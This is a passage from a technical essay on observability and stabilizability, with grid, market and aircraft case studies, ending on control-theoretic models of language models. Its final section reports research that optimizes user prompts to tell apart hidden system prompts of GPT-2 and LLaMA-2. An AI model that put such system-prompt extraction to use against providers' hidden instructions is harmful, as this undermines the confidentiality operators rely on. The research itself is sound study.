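for some increasing functions σ₁, σ₂ and σ₃ that are zero at zero. The energy of a large state can then rise only if a large reading or input accompanies it. Finding such a function usually takes good knowledge of the equations of the hidden part, over the whole range of states the plant might reach.

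### Observers and controllers in nonlinear plants

In a linear plant, an engineer can design the observer and the feedback separately. Praly and Arcak (2004) call the absence of a general separation property like this one of the major difficulties of nonlinear control. Even with a working observer, a controller that treats the estimates as true can drive a nonlinear plant's state to infinity in finite time, before the estimates converge.

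It may even be that no controller works from every starting state. Mazenc, Praly and Dayawansa (1994), in *Global stabilization by output feedback*, showed this for plants that are both observable and stabilizable. An unmeasured state can escape in finite time while the readings remain bounded. To see how, take a cart whose speed v feeds on itself:

x′ = v

v′ = v³ + u

y = x

A controller that measured both states could use u = −v³ − x − v, which leaves a stable linear plant. The speed is also observable, because it is the rate of change of the reading. But without control, a cart that starts at speed 10 moves only 0.1 before its speed becomes infinite, after 0.005 time units. From speed 100 it moves only 0.01, and the distance keeps shrinking as the starting speed increases. So for any given controller, some starting speed is so high that the controller gets almost no information before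 it is too late to act.

Stabilization is much easier if the designer knows a limit on the starting state. Teel and Praly (1994), in *Semi-global stabilizability by output feedback*, consider plants whose state is a fixed function of the input, the output and finitely many of their derivatives. If full-state feedback can stabilize such a plant, then for any bounded set of starting states, some controller can stabilize it using only the output. A larger set may need a different controller. The cart meets these requirements, so for any maximum starting speed, such as 10 or 100, some output-only controller can stabilize it from all speeds up to that maximum, but no single output-only controller works for every starting speed.

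In *A Separation Principle for the Control of a Class of Nonlinear Systems*, Atassi and Khalil use a very fast observer to recover much of the ability to design the controller and observer separately. A fast observer can, however, make the estimation error grow temporarily. If an observer for the ordinary frictionless cart has both error eigenvalues at −100, an initial error of 1 in the position makes the speed estimate wrong by 37 after 0.01 time units. A controller that acted on that estimate could drive a nonlinear plant out of its safe region. The remedy is to cap the input at the largest value the feedback would need if it measured the true state. This limits the damage during the brief peak in the error, and the estimates are good soon afterwards. Khalil and Praly (2013) explain that as the observer becomes faster, the plant's path approaches the one it would follow if the controller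 measured every state.

No matter how fast the observer is, the designer needs a bound on the hidden states, such as output-to-state stability, that holds for the largest errors that may occur in the plant.

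## Unknown inputs and divided control

The theorem on detectability and stabilizability assumes that the controller knows every input and that a single controller receives all the readings. In practice, leaks, wind and other people's decisions also affect a plant, and different operators often read different gauges and control different valves. If either assumption fails, controllers may be unable to stabilize a plant or estimate its state correctly, even if it is detectable and stabilizable.

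### When the controller does not know every input

Let d be an unknown input, a push that the controller neither chooses nor measures. The plant becomes

x′ = Ax + Bu + Fd, y = Cx + Gd

where F shows which states the push acts on, and G shows how it affects the gauges directly. In the earlier proof, the known input u cancelled out of the observer's error. The unknown input doesn't, and the error now follows e′ = (A − LC)e + (F − LG)d.

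Niederwieser (2024), in *Unknown Input Observer Design for Linear Time-Invariant Multivariable Systems*, simulates an ordinary observer for a seven-state model of a light aircraft, with a rudder fault as the unknown input. With observer eigenvalues from −1 to −7, the estimation errors settle into a band of about ±0.8 instead of decaying to zero. Faster eigenvalues, from −6 to −12, narrow the band only to about ±0.6 and raise the largest gain from about 105 to about 6,600.

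Malo Hautus defined a stricter condition for such plants in *Strong detectability and observers* (1983). A plant is strongly detectable if its state tends to zero whenever its output stays at zero, for every starting state and every unknown input. Because the plant is linear, the states of any two runs with the same output then converge to each other, even if their unknown inputs differ.

The test for strong detectability is the PBH test with an extra column for each unknown input. With n states and m independent unknown inputs, the matrix [A − λI F; C G] must have rank n + m whenever Re λ ≥ 0. If the rank is lower at some λ, the plant can move as e^(λt)v, with v nonzero, under an unknown input e^(λt)w while the output stays at zero. An invariant zero is a value of λ at which the rank drops below its usual level. Strong detectability therefore requires the usual rank to be n + m and every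 invariant zero to have a negative real part. Niederwieser notes that the rank can reach n + m only if there are at least as many independent readings as unknown inputs.

Suppose the tanks with the faulty valves have a gauge in the first tank and a tap there that adds or removes water at an unknown rate d. The determinant of the test matrix is λ + 0.95, so the only invariant zero is −0.95. For the reading to stay at zero with the pump off, the tap must remove exactly the water that arrives from the second tank. The level in the second tank then follows x₂′ = −0.95x₂, so any surplus drains away.

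If the second tank had a worse valve, which let in an extra 1.5 centimetres per hour for each centimetre of surplus instead of 0.1, the equation would be x₂′ = +0.45x₂. The second tank could then overflow while the first gauge read zero. The plant would still be observable in Kalman's sense, because without the tap the surplus would soon show in the first tank.

A plant whose modes all decay can still fail to be detectable when an input is unknown. Darouach (2026), in *Strong Functional Observability and Strong Functional Detectability*, gives the example x′ = −½x + d, where d is the unknown input and the gauge reads x − d. If d always equals x, the gauge reads zero while x grows exponentially at a rate of ½.

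### Unknown-input observers

An unknown-input observer estimates the state without knowing d. For the original tanks with the tap in the first one, a single equation is enough:

x̂₂′ = 1.05y − 0.95x̂₂

The observer takes x₁ directly from the gauge, so it doesn't need the equation containing d. The error in x̂₂ decays as e^(−0.95t) whatever the tap does. No gain can speed up this decay, because −0.95 is the invariant zero.

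If the tap is in the second tank instead, the observer has to work backwards from the first. Rearranging the equation for the first tank gives x₂ = (y′ + 0.95y − u)/1.05, which requires y′, the rate of change of the reading. Calculating y′ amplifies fast noise. If the gauge has a ripple of 0.01 centimetres that repeats every minute, the estimate of x₂ is off by up to 3.6 centimetres.

For this reason Hautus also defined strong* detectability, under which the state must tend to zero whenever the output merely tends to zero. A plant has a linear observer that does not differentiate the readings and whose error always tends to zero exactly when the plant is strong* detectable. Strong* detectability requires strong detectability and also requires every unknown input to show in the readings or their first derivatives. A tap in the second tank shows only in the second derivative of the reading,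 so it does not meet this requirement.

Darouach gives an example of a similar plant whose reading is sin(t²)/(t + 1). The reading fades to zero, but it oscillates faster and faster, and the hidden state keeps swinging between about −2 and 2. The unknown input must grow without limit to produce this motion.

The task is easier if the designer knows a limit on the unknown input. Niederwieser's observers use a differentiator that, without noise, finds the exact derivatives in finite time. They work for the aircraft, where the fault moves the rudder, the rudder changes the yaw rate, and the yaw rate changes the measured yaw angle. Accepting a slower estimate also helps. Di Loreto and Ébérard restate a theorem by Hautus that strong detectability alone is enough to recover a smoothed version of the state. Sundaram's *Observers for Linear Systems with Unknown Inputs* (2005) uses delayed observers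 to cover more plants.

Strong detectability can require many more sensors than ordinary detectability, which needs none if every mode decays. Woodford proves in *Robust Sensor Selection Strong Detectability* that finding the cheapest set of sensors that makes a plant strongly detectable is NP-hard, even if every mode decays.

### Passive and deciding hidden parts

No plant is strongly detectable if an unknown input acts only on its hidden part. Take x₃, the unmeasured state of the earlier three-state plant, once x₁ has settled, and add a push:

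x₃′ = −2x₃ + d

A constant push D moves x₃ to D/2, and the gauge shows nothing. The table gives the effect of other pushes.

| Push d | What x₃ does |
|---|---|
| None | Decays at −2 |
| Anything between −D and D | Stays within D/2 of zero if it starts there |
| −x₃ | Decays at −3 |
| 3x₃ | Grows at +1 |
| 3x₃, but never more than D in size | Grows at first, then levels off at D/2 |

For a push of limited size, the harm is at most the size of the push divided by the rate of decay. A designer who can tolerate values of x₃ up to 10 can leave x₃ unmeasured if no push on it exceeds 20. If the hidden part has several states, the limit also depends on how strongly they affect one another. In the earlier pair with a coupling of 100, a constant push D on x₂ moves x₁ to 50D.

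The push may grow without limit if it responds to x₃. With d = 3x₃, the hidden state doubles every 0.69 time units, even though the equipment that made it decay has not changed. It therefore matters whether a hidden part is passive or contains a decision-maker. In a passive part, physical effects such as friction or leakage determine how the part responds to its own errors. A decision-maker, such as a thermostat or a manager, measures the hidden state and sets the push accordingly.

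A decision-maker can also make a hidden part safer. If d = kx₃, then x₃ decays for any k below 2, and a negative k makes it decay faster than it would alone. But k depends on the decision-maker's rule, not on the equipment. An engineer might inspect the plant on Monday, when k is 1, and find that x₃ decays. If the decision-maker changes k to 3 on Tuesday, x₃ starts to grow, although the hardware and the readings stay the same.

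The most reliable protection is a physical limit on the push, such as a small valve, because it works whatever the rule is. The designer still has to calculate the limit for the worst possible timing. Suppose a hidden state z swings like a pendulum with little friction, following z″ + 0.02z′ + z = d, where d is the push. Under a constant push of 1, z settles 1 unit from zero. If a push of the same size always acts in the direction of motion, z eventually swings about 64 units each way.

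Another option is to measure the push. Recording the decisions, as monitors of AI agents can do, makes d a known input. If d = 3x₃, the record also reveals x₃, so the three-state plant becomes detectable again.

Strong detectability allows for any unknown input, including one chosen by an adversary. *Simultaneous Input and State Set-Valued Observers with Applications to Attack-Resilient Estimation* (Yong, 2018) links it to estimating the state of a system under attack.

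### One plant, two stations

Now suppose there are no unknown inputs, but two stations share control of the plant x′ = x + u. Station 1 sets u without any measurements, and station 2 can only measure x. A single controller that did both could set u = −2x, which gives x′ = −x. Working separately, the two stations can't stabilize the plant, because station 1 sends the same inputs wherever x starts.

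Shih-Ho Wang and Edward Davison studied the general problem in 1973. When each station computes its inputs by multiplying its own readings by constants, a decentralized fixed mode is an eigenvalue of the plant that stays the same whatever the constants are. In the example, station 1 has no reading to multiply and station 2 has no input to set, so the eigenvalue 1 is fixed.

Wang and Davison concluded that even linear controllers with memory can't move fixed modes, but they can bring the other modes as close as the designer likes to chosen values. With linear rules that do not change over time, the stations can therefore stabilize the plant if and only if every fixed mode decays.

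Alavian and Rotkowitz (2017) report in *Constructive Stabilization and Pole Placement by Arbitrary Decentralized Architectures* that the 1973 paper proved only the first step of each result and left out a difficult induction. They supply the full proofs and extend them to any arrangement in which some inputs may depend on some readings but not others. If every input may depend on every reading, the fixed modes are exactly the uncontrollable or unobservable modes, so the condition becomes detectability plus stabilizability.

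Stations can sometimes communicate through the plant, without sending each other messages directly. Write x₁ for x and add a second state x₂, with x₂′ = −x₂ + u₂, where station 2 sets u₂ and station 1 measures x₂. If station 2 sets u₂ = x₁, then x₂′ = x₁ − x₂. The two states now follow the first two equations of the three-state plant, so station 1 can stabilize both with the observer designed for those equations and the rule u = −3x̂₁.

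Some fixed modes also disappear if the stations can change their rules over time. Suppose the only route from station 2 to station 1 runs through machinery that blocks signals proportional to e^t. With a linear rule that never changes, station 2 can report the growth of x only through such a signal. If station 2 varies its rule, it can send the same information in another form.

Gong and Aldeen (1997), in *Stabilization of Decentralized Control Systems*, determine which fixed modes no controllers can remove, however complicated. They draw an arrow from one station to another if the first station's input affects the second station's reading. They then treat stations that can reach one another by following the arrows as a single station. Fixed modes that remain after this merger are permanent. In the plant x′ = x + u, an arrow leads from station 1 to station 2 but none leads back, so the stations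 remain separate and the growing mode is permanent.

### What communication restores

A message line from station 2 to station 1 makes that plant stabilizable. By the data-rate theorem, the line needs to carry only slightly more than one bit in the time x takes to double. A line in the other direction would not help, because station 1 would still receive no information about x.

*A Class of LTI Distributed Observers for LTI Plants* (Park and Martins, 2014) extends this to networks of any size. Each station has only some of the gauges but estimates the whole state. At each step, each station averages its own estimate with those it receives from its neighbours, uses the plant model to predict the next state, and corrects the prediction using its own readings and some extra memory.

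Whether this works depends on the network's source components. A source component is a group of stations that receives no messages from outside. Within the group, messages can travel from any member to any other, directly or through other members. Every station can recover the whole state if and only if the plant is detectable from the combined readings of each source component. If one source component fails this test, no other scheme on the same network can succeed, even if it is nonlinear or changes over time. If all pass and the plant is stabilizable, controllers can stabilize it by exchanging their internal states over the network.

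For example, a head office that sends instructions to every branch but receives no reports is a source component by itself. It can estimate the state only if the plant is detectable from the head office's own readings, however well informed the branches are. If a branch that hears from all the others also reported to the head office, every station would belong to a single source component. The plant would then only need to be detectable from all the readings together, even if no station could detect every unstable mode alone.

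If each station sends its neighbours only its own readings, information never travels more than one link. Sending estimates lets information travel further, because an estimate also includes what the sender has learned from others. The stations could instead relay every raw reading across the network, but Park and Martins warn that this takes a great deal of memory and communication. *Distributed Observers for LTI Systems* (2016) extends a related design to networks that lose messages or have failing sensors.

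A station that estimates the state while others act may not know the inputs they choose, which are then unknown inputs for that station. *Distributed Observer and Controller Design for Linear Systems* (2025) addresses this case, assuming that the inputs each station doesn't know are bounded and that the controls can act wherever outside disturbances do. The plant must also be "collectively strongly detectable", a condition on the combined readings of all the stations. If every station knows every input, this condition reduces to ordinary detectability from the combined readings. Otherwise, it holds whenever the combined readings at any one moment determine every state, though it may also hold with less.

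## Power grids, electronic markets and aircraft

The operators of power grids, stock exchanges and fighter aircraft correct systems that they can observe only in part. None of these systems is linear, and a grid's coefficients change from hour to hour, so the theorem on detectability and stabilizability applies only approximately, near one operating point. One can still ask whether the measurements showed the unstable motion, and whether anyone could counteract it strongly and quickly enough.

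### Oscillations between regions

All the generators on an alternating-current grid turn in step. The long lines between regions act somewhat like springs, so after a disturbance the generators in one region may speed up while those in another slow down, and then the reverse, in a cycle that repeats every few seconds. Engineers call this pattern an interarea mode. In *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes*, Venkatasubramanian, Menuka and colleagues (2026) used a plant model of the western North American grid that has 5,577 generators. In *Thirty Years after 1996*, Trudnowski (2026) lists only five main interarea modes for the same grid, with periods between about 1 and 5 seconds.

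Grid engineers measure a mode's stability by its damping ratio, −Re λ/|λ|, usually given as a percentage. At 8%, each swing is about 40% smaller than the one before. At 2% it is only 12% smaller, and at any negative value the swings grow.

On 10 August 1996 a growing oscillation split the western grid into four islands and cut off 7.49 million customers. Flows from north to south were high, and several major lines were already out of service. At 15:42:37 a line in Oregon sagged close to a tree and flashed over, and its loss also disconnected a neighbouring line. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues report that the damping of the main north–south oscillation mode fell from about 8% to 2%. Five minutes later another line sagged into a tree, and thirteen generating units at the McNary dam began to shut down because their protection equipment malfunctioned.

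Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt (1999) reconstructed what followed in *Model Validation for the August 10,1996 WSCC System Outage*. At first the oscillation stayed the same size. Then the automatic control that restores the grid's frequency raised the output of dams on the upper Columbia River. This put more load on the weakened lines, and the damping fell to −2.66%. The Pacific DC Intertie, a direct-current line from the Columbia River to Los Angeles, also began to swing. By the end the damping was −7.62%, which makes each swing about 60% larger than the last. The lines between Oregon and California tripped 75 seconds after the first unit at McNary.

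Recordings of voltage and power flow clearly showed the oscillation, so the engineers' main problem was interpreting the readings in time rather than measuring the unstable mode. According to Trudnowski, no synchronized measurements across the grid existed in 1996, so nobody could tell which regions were swinging against which, and methods for estimating damping from recordings were rudimentary.

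The plant model also gave the wrong sign for the damping. When Kosterev and colleagues simulated the same events with the standard data, they got a stable, well-damped response, so an engineer using that model would have found no unstable mode to watch for. To reproduce the recordings, they had to add details of the DC line, the automatic frequency control and the voltage controls at several dams. They also had to stop the simulated large steam plants from responding quickly to the fall in frequency, and represent the motors in air conditioners and irrigation pumps.

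The ability to damp the oscillations was also limited. Many generators have power system stabilizers, which damp oscillations by adjusting the current that magnetizes the rotor. Trudnowski thinks that tuning the most important ones to the interarea modes might have prevented the breakup. But a stabilizer can make only small changes to the signal that controls this current, and it adds no damping once it reaches its limit, which often happens when damping is most needed.

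### Damping a continent with one power line

The DC line that made the oscillation worse in 1996 can also damp it, because its power responds within hundredths of a second. Engineers first tried this in the 1970s, using the power flow on nearby AC lines as the measurement. Their controller damped the mode it was designed for but destabilized another, a case of spillover, and they eventually switched it off.

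*PDCI Damping Controller Test Results and Project Summary* (Schoenwald, Pierre and colleagues, 2019) describes a newer controller that compares the frequency near the northern end of the DC line with the frequency near the California border. In the main tests, it changed the power on the line by 9 to 15 megawatts (MW) for each thousandth of a hertz of difference, up to a limit of 125 MW. The engineers set the grid swinging by connecting a 1,400 MW resistor at a dam for half a second, and compared the damping of the main north–south mode with the controller on and off.

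| Year | Gain (MW per thousandth of a hertz) | Damping, controller off | Damping, controller on | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 9 | 11.7% | 16.1% | 4.4 |
| 2016 | 12 | 12.7% | 17.8% | 5.1 |
| 2017 | 9 | 13.1% | 14.4% | 1.3 |
| 2017 | 12 | 13.3% | 16.1% | 2.8 |
| 2018 | 9 | 9.8% | 15.8% | 6.0 |
| 2018 | 15 | 10.2% | 16.1% | 5.9 |

Noise makes the individual figures uncertain, but the damping rose in all six tests. An extra 4 percentage points would have mattered a great deal when the damping was 2%. However, the grid was already well damped during the tests, so they do not show how the controller would perform in an emergency. In 1996 the swings on the lines to California reached 1,600 MW, so a controller limited to 125 MW would have had to stop them while they were still small.

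The controller had little or no effect on the other modes. The DC line has a large entry in the pole vector of one mode and small entries in those of the rest. The mode in which Alberta swings against the rest of the grid responds best to generators in Alberta, and an east–west mode, which engineers did not know of in 1996, responds to generators around Colorado. For a mode centred on British Columbia, Trudnowski still lists the best point of control as "unknown". Operators can leave these modes uncontrolled only while they decay by themselves.

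Their evidence that the modes decay comes from regular tests. For more than two decades, the Bonneville Power Administration, which runs much of the transmission grid in the Pacific Northwest, has sent small test signals through the DC line and pulsed the resistor, and engineers estimate the damping of each mode from the response. Each estimate holds only for the grid conditions on the day of the test. Using a plant model that reproduces the 1996 breakup, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues removed each of the three main lines between Oregon and California in turn. Removing either of two lines lowered the damping from 4.8% to about 2%, and removing the third lowered it to −4.1%. In two snapshots of the grid from April 2026, opening two major lines within California lowered the damping by only 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points.

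The controller ran unattended for a month in 2018, but as of August 2026 it was not operating. Trudnowski notes that damping problems have eased since about 2015, as solar power in southern California changed the flows between the regions. The improvement therefore depends partly on the pattern of flows, and could reverse if that pattern changed.

### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, at 12:33, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, convened a panel of 49 experts, which published its final report in March 2026. The panel found no single cause. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the findings, calls the event the first European blackout driven by overvoltage.

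Two oscillations came first. One, at 0.63 hertz, began at 12:03, and the panel traced it to a power-electronic converter in southern Spain. The other, at 0.2 hertz, began at 12:19 and was a well-known mode of the European grid. Operators saw both and responded by reducing exports to France, reconnecting eleven lines within Spain and changing the control of the DC link to France. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues report that the damping rose from near zero to about 6% for the first oscillation and 4% for the second. Both oscillations died out, but EPRI, an American research institute for the power industry, considers the measures relatively ineffective because its estimates of damping were close to zero. EPRI's estimates come from periods within the oscillations and the higher ones from the end of each, so the two sets need not conflict.

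The same measures raised the voltage. Voltage on a transmission grid depends largely on reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that flows back and forth without doing net work. A long line produces reactive power but also consumes it when heavily loaded, so reconnecting lines and reducing exports left a surplus. Operators can absorb a surplus with coils called shunt reactors, but they had disconnected some of these when the voltage dipped during the oscillations. At 12:32 about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected, and staff had to connect the rest by hand.

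The collapse took about a minute and a half, according to the account in Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 MW and absorb less reactive power |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz supplying 727 MW disconnect |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW disconnects in several provinces |
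| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The AC lines to France trip |
| 12:33:24 | The DC link to France, the last connection, trips |

Many of the power plants had been absorbing reactive power. When high voltage made one disconnect, it stopped absorbing reactive power, and the voltage at neighbouring plants rose further. Until then, small voltage deviations had settled, but deviations large enough to disconnect plants grew. The grid behaved like a nonlinear system that is stable near its operating point and unstable further away.

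Operators could not see how close the cascade was. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, note that an overvoltage relay, which disconnects a plant, often measures the voltage on the plant's side of a transformer, and that control rooms often do not receive this reading. Just before the Granada trip, the 400-kilovolt grid was at 417.9 kilovolts, within the normal European limit of 420. The companies running the local grids also had no actual production data for generators below 1 MW, including rooftop solar, according to pv magazine. Because many owners lacked fault records, the panel never learned why some plants disconnected.

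Operators also had too little fast control over the voltage. Most renewable plants kept their reactive power in fixed proportion to their output and did not adjust it in response to voltage. Only ten conventional plants were providing fast voltage support, few of them in the south, according to a presentation from EPRG (2026), an energy research group at Cambridge. Some of these plants supplied less support than the rules required. Albustami and Taha cite the panel's finding that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds. Automatic load shedding worked as designed, but it was meant for a shortage of generation, in which frequency falls. Disconnecting customers reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage.

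The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2026), denies that any failure of its own caused the blackout. It presented a simulation in which the cascade does not happen if generators follow the rules on voltage control. The panel did not assign liability, and its list of causes includes the generators' weak support but also the manually operated reactors and the narrow gap between the voltages Spain permitted and those at which plants could disconnect. Some commentators blamed a lack of heavy spinning machines, whose inertia slows changes in frequency. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) quotes the panel's conclusion that even much more inertia would not have kept the grid synchronized.

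Poor observation and a lack of authority both contributed to the blackout, but the lack of authority was more important. In the last 38 seconds, even operators with perfect information would have had no fast enough way to act, whereas the panel's simulations show that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Better information would have helped earlier, because an operator who knew at 12:25 how little margin the relays had left could still have connected more reactors by hand. The panel's recommendations address both problems and include automatic reactors, renewable plants that respond to voltage, and better monitoring of small generators.

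### Five seconds in the futures market

An exchange can observe every order and trade on its own market, but not traders' plans, holdings or algorithms. The dangerous instability occurs when a falling price makes traders sell or withdraw, which pushes the price down further.

On 6 May 2010 this happened in the E-Mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, reconstructed the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. At 2:32 p.m. an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This raised the volume, so the program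 sold faster.

The price fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes, and the value of the waiting buy orders shrank to less than 1% of its level that morning. At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers paused trading in the contract for five seconds. The rule behind the pause used only data from the exchange's own order book, and applied when automatic sell orders waiting there would have pushed the price beyond a set range. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to recover, although the large selling program kept running for several more minutes.

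The exchange did not know who was selling or why. Regulators took almost five months to work that out, and their account was still incomplete. In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a London-based trader, with spoofing by placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel, and alleged that these orders had contributed to the crash. Sarao pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing in 2016, but how much his orders contributed to the crash is disputed.

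The regulators' explanation that the pause caused the recovery is plausible, since selling pressure eased during the five seconds and buyers returned, but a single case does not prove it. A pause works only if traders use the time to reconsider and buyers come back. This pause also protected only one contract. In the following minutes, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from their earlier values, some at a penny and some at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

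US regulators have since extended automatic limits to the whole stock market. A large company's share price must normally stay within 5% of its average over the previous five minutes. If it stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. A fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close halts all share trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The SEC also ordered a combined record of orders and trades across exchanges, which is mainly useful for investigating crashes afterwards.

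Trading halts can also make a fall worse. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that stopped share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall in its main index, and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. On the first day, 4 January, the index reached both limits, the second within minutes of the restart. On 7 January trading ended for the day less than half an hour after the opening, and the regulator then suspended the rule. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows with a mathematical model how this can happen. As the price approaches the limit, traders sell at once for fear of being unable to sell later, which makes prices more volatile and the limit more likely to be reached.

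On 24 August 2015, rules for individual securities in the United States triggered nearly 1,300 trading halts. Many of the halts affected funds that hold baskets of shares. Traders normally keep such a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds by buying one and selling the other, which is difficult when either is halted. The halts therefore blocked some of the trading that would have corrected the prices.

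Traders change their behaviour in response to the rules for trading halts, so an exchange cannot assume that the unobserved part of a market will behave as it did before those rules existed.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

Aircraft designers face a related problem when they use software too complex to verify fully. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), the computer scientist Lui Sha proposed an arrangement called Simplex. A complex controller normally runs the system, but a monitor switches to a simple, verified controller before the system reaches a state from which it could not recover.

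The designer chooses a simple feedback rule u = −Kx that makes the plant stable and finds a matrix P for which V = xᵀPx always decreases under that rule. The states with V below some number c form an ellipsoid. If the ellipsoid lies within the safety and actuator limits, the simple controller can keep any state that starts in the ellipsoid from leaving it. The monitor calculates V at regular intervals and switches to the simple controller before the state can leave the ellipsoid.

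In the earlier plant x′ = x + u, with u between −1 and 1, no controller can bring x back once it reaches 1. If the monitor checks x every 0.1 time units, then in the worst case the complex controller sets u = 1 just after a check, and x grows to (x + 1)e^0.1 − 1 by the next one. This stays below 1 if x was at most 0.8, so the monitor doesn't have to switch to u = −1 until a check finds x above 0.8. If it checks only every 0.5 time units, it must switch at about 0.2, which leaves the complex controller much less room.

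The monitor needs no information about how the complex controller works. The complex controller acts only through actuators that the monitor can take away, unlike the unmeasured decision-maker in the three-state plant. The designer still has to measure or estimate the plant's state, and needs an accurate plant model for the simple controller. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a practical example. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, and its secondary controller uses the older control laws of the Boeing 747.

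The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System applies a similar idea to pilots. It has flown on F-16 fighters since 2014. The system continuously predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, and compares this path with a stored map of the terrain. If the pilot has not acted when it is almost too late to avoid the ground, the system performs the manoeuvre itself. Its designers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering with the pilot second and avoiding collisions third, because pilots switch off a system that interferes too often.

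During a training flight over Arizona in May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn at about 17,000 feet. The aircraft dived faster than sound until the system levelled the wings and pulled up below 9,000 feet. By 2019 the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credited the system with saving eight pilots in seven incidents, and the number has since grown. Counting these pilots as saved means assuming that they would otherwise have crashed, which is hard to doubt when a pilot was unconscious.

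The system needs only the aircraft's motion, its position and the map. It does not measure whether the pilot is awake, confused or distracted. An error in any of its inputs, or an obstacle missing from the map, can make it fail.

On the Boeing 737 MAX, an automatic flight control function called MCAS pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the wing was at too steep an angle to the air. False sensor readings activated MCAS repeatedly on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and 346 people died in the crashes. MCAS had ample authority over the aircraft's pitch, but it acted on a false measurement of the aircraft's state.

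### Which cases met the two conditions

| Case | Did the instability show in the measurements? | Could anyone act on it in time? | Grounds for confidence beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western grid, 1996 | Yes, but nobody was tracking its damping | Not enough, and two automatic controls made it worse | A plant model that wrongly predicted decay |
| DC line controller, 2016–2018 | Yes, at two places | Yes, for one mode and up to 125 MW | Simulations and nearly 100 earlier tests on the real grid |
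| Iberian oscillations, 2025 | Yes | Yes | A known mode and an agreed procedure |
| Iberian voltage, 2025 | Only partly, since relay voltages were often missing | No | Limits on grid voltage that ignored many relays |
| E-Mini futures, 2010 | Yes, in the order book | The exchange could stop trading but not supply buyers | A rule of thumb |
| F-16 near the ground | Yes, if the position and map are right | Yes, until the last safe moment | Physics and flight tests |

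The F-16 system meets both conditions most clearly. Engineers know how the aircraft responds to its controls, and they can test the recovery in flight. They cannot predict what the pilot will do, but they don't need to, because the system can override any decision the pilot makes.

The DC line controller meets the conditions for the mode it was built for. For the other modes, its operators rely on repeated measurements showing that those modes decay. These measurements are good evidence for the state the grid was in when they were made, but a single line failure can change the damping by several points within seconds. The Spanish operators had good reason to expect that reconnecting lines would damp the oscillations, but they could not calculate how much closer this brought the grid to a different instability.

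The exchange had the least reason for confidence. Nobody has market equations comparable to those for aircraft, and testing a rule before it takes effect may not show how traders will respond to it. The five-second pause may have worked in 2010 partly because it was too short and unexpected for traders to plan around.

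## Control-theoretic models of AI systems

Engineers working on the power grid and the F-16 had equations for the plant (the system being controlled), or at least recordings of its behavior. Some researchers now treat an AI system as the plant. They have measured how well people can steer real language models and how much of a model's state can be inferred from its text. However, the most informative theorems about stability and hidden states apply to plant models with a few states and simple equations.

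### What counts as the state

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, describe it as four dynamical systems nested inside one another:

| Axis | State | One step |
|---|---|---|
| Token | The list of numbers that represents one position in the text | Moving to the next position |
| Depth | The activations, which are such lists for all positions at once | Passing through one layer of the network |
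| Generation | The text so far | Producing one more token |
| Interaction | The context, including responses from users and software | Giving a whole answer and receiving a response |

Training adds a slower loop whose state is the model's weights, the numbers it adjusts. Amo Alonso and Pavone argue for feedback while the model runs, because no training procedure can prepare a model for every user and task. They point out that engineers learned to control jet engines by sensing a few important quantities, without solving the full equations.

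A pass through the network ends at the last layer, and an answer ends after finitely many tokens, so neither can grow without limit as an unstable mode does. A conversation or an agent's work on a company's systems can go on indefinitely, but the loop then runs through the outside world, which Amo Alonso and Pavone describe as unknown, partially observed and outside the model's control.

### Recovering hidden states from text

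Research on language models as plants began with controllability. In 2023, *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Witkowski et al.) treated prompting as a control problem, and *Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada et al.) studied the controllability of language models.

In *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024) asked whether language models are observable. They take the state to be the last c tokens, where c is the maximum number of tokens the model can take into account. Each new token pushes out the oldest. If no new tokens entered, the old contents would be gone after c steps. All the eigenvalues of this shift are therefore zero, so an error about the contents cannot last.

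The output is what the network computes, and the model chooses its next token from it. Liu and colleagues prove that somebody who sees the output for t steps knows the last t tokens of the state, and after c steps knows all c tokens. This is almost trivial, because the state is the text on the screen. The result fails for some models that feed lists of numbers back to themselves instead of tokens, and no amount of output identifies the state of those models.

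A system prompt, an instruction that the provider adds and the user does not see, can also make an ordinary model unobservable. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B with 100 possible system prompts of one token each and compared up to 100 tokens of output. The largest group of system prompts that produced identical text contained about 35% of them for GPT-2 and 20% for LLaMA-2-7B. They then optimized a user prompt to tell the hidden prompts apart. In a test on GPT-2 with 1,000 hidden prompts, this reduced the largest group to about 1%, so some prompts were still indistinguishable. Both models are old and weak by current standards, and real system prompts are far longer than one token, so the percentages may be very different today.

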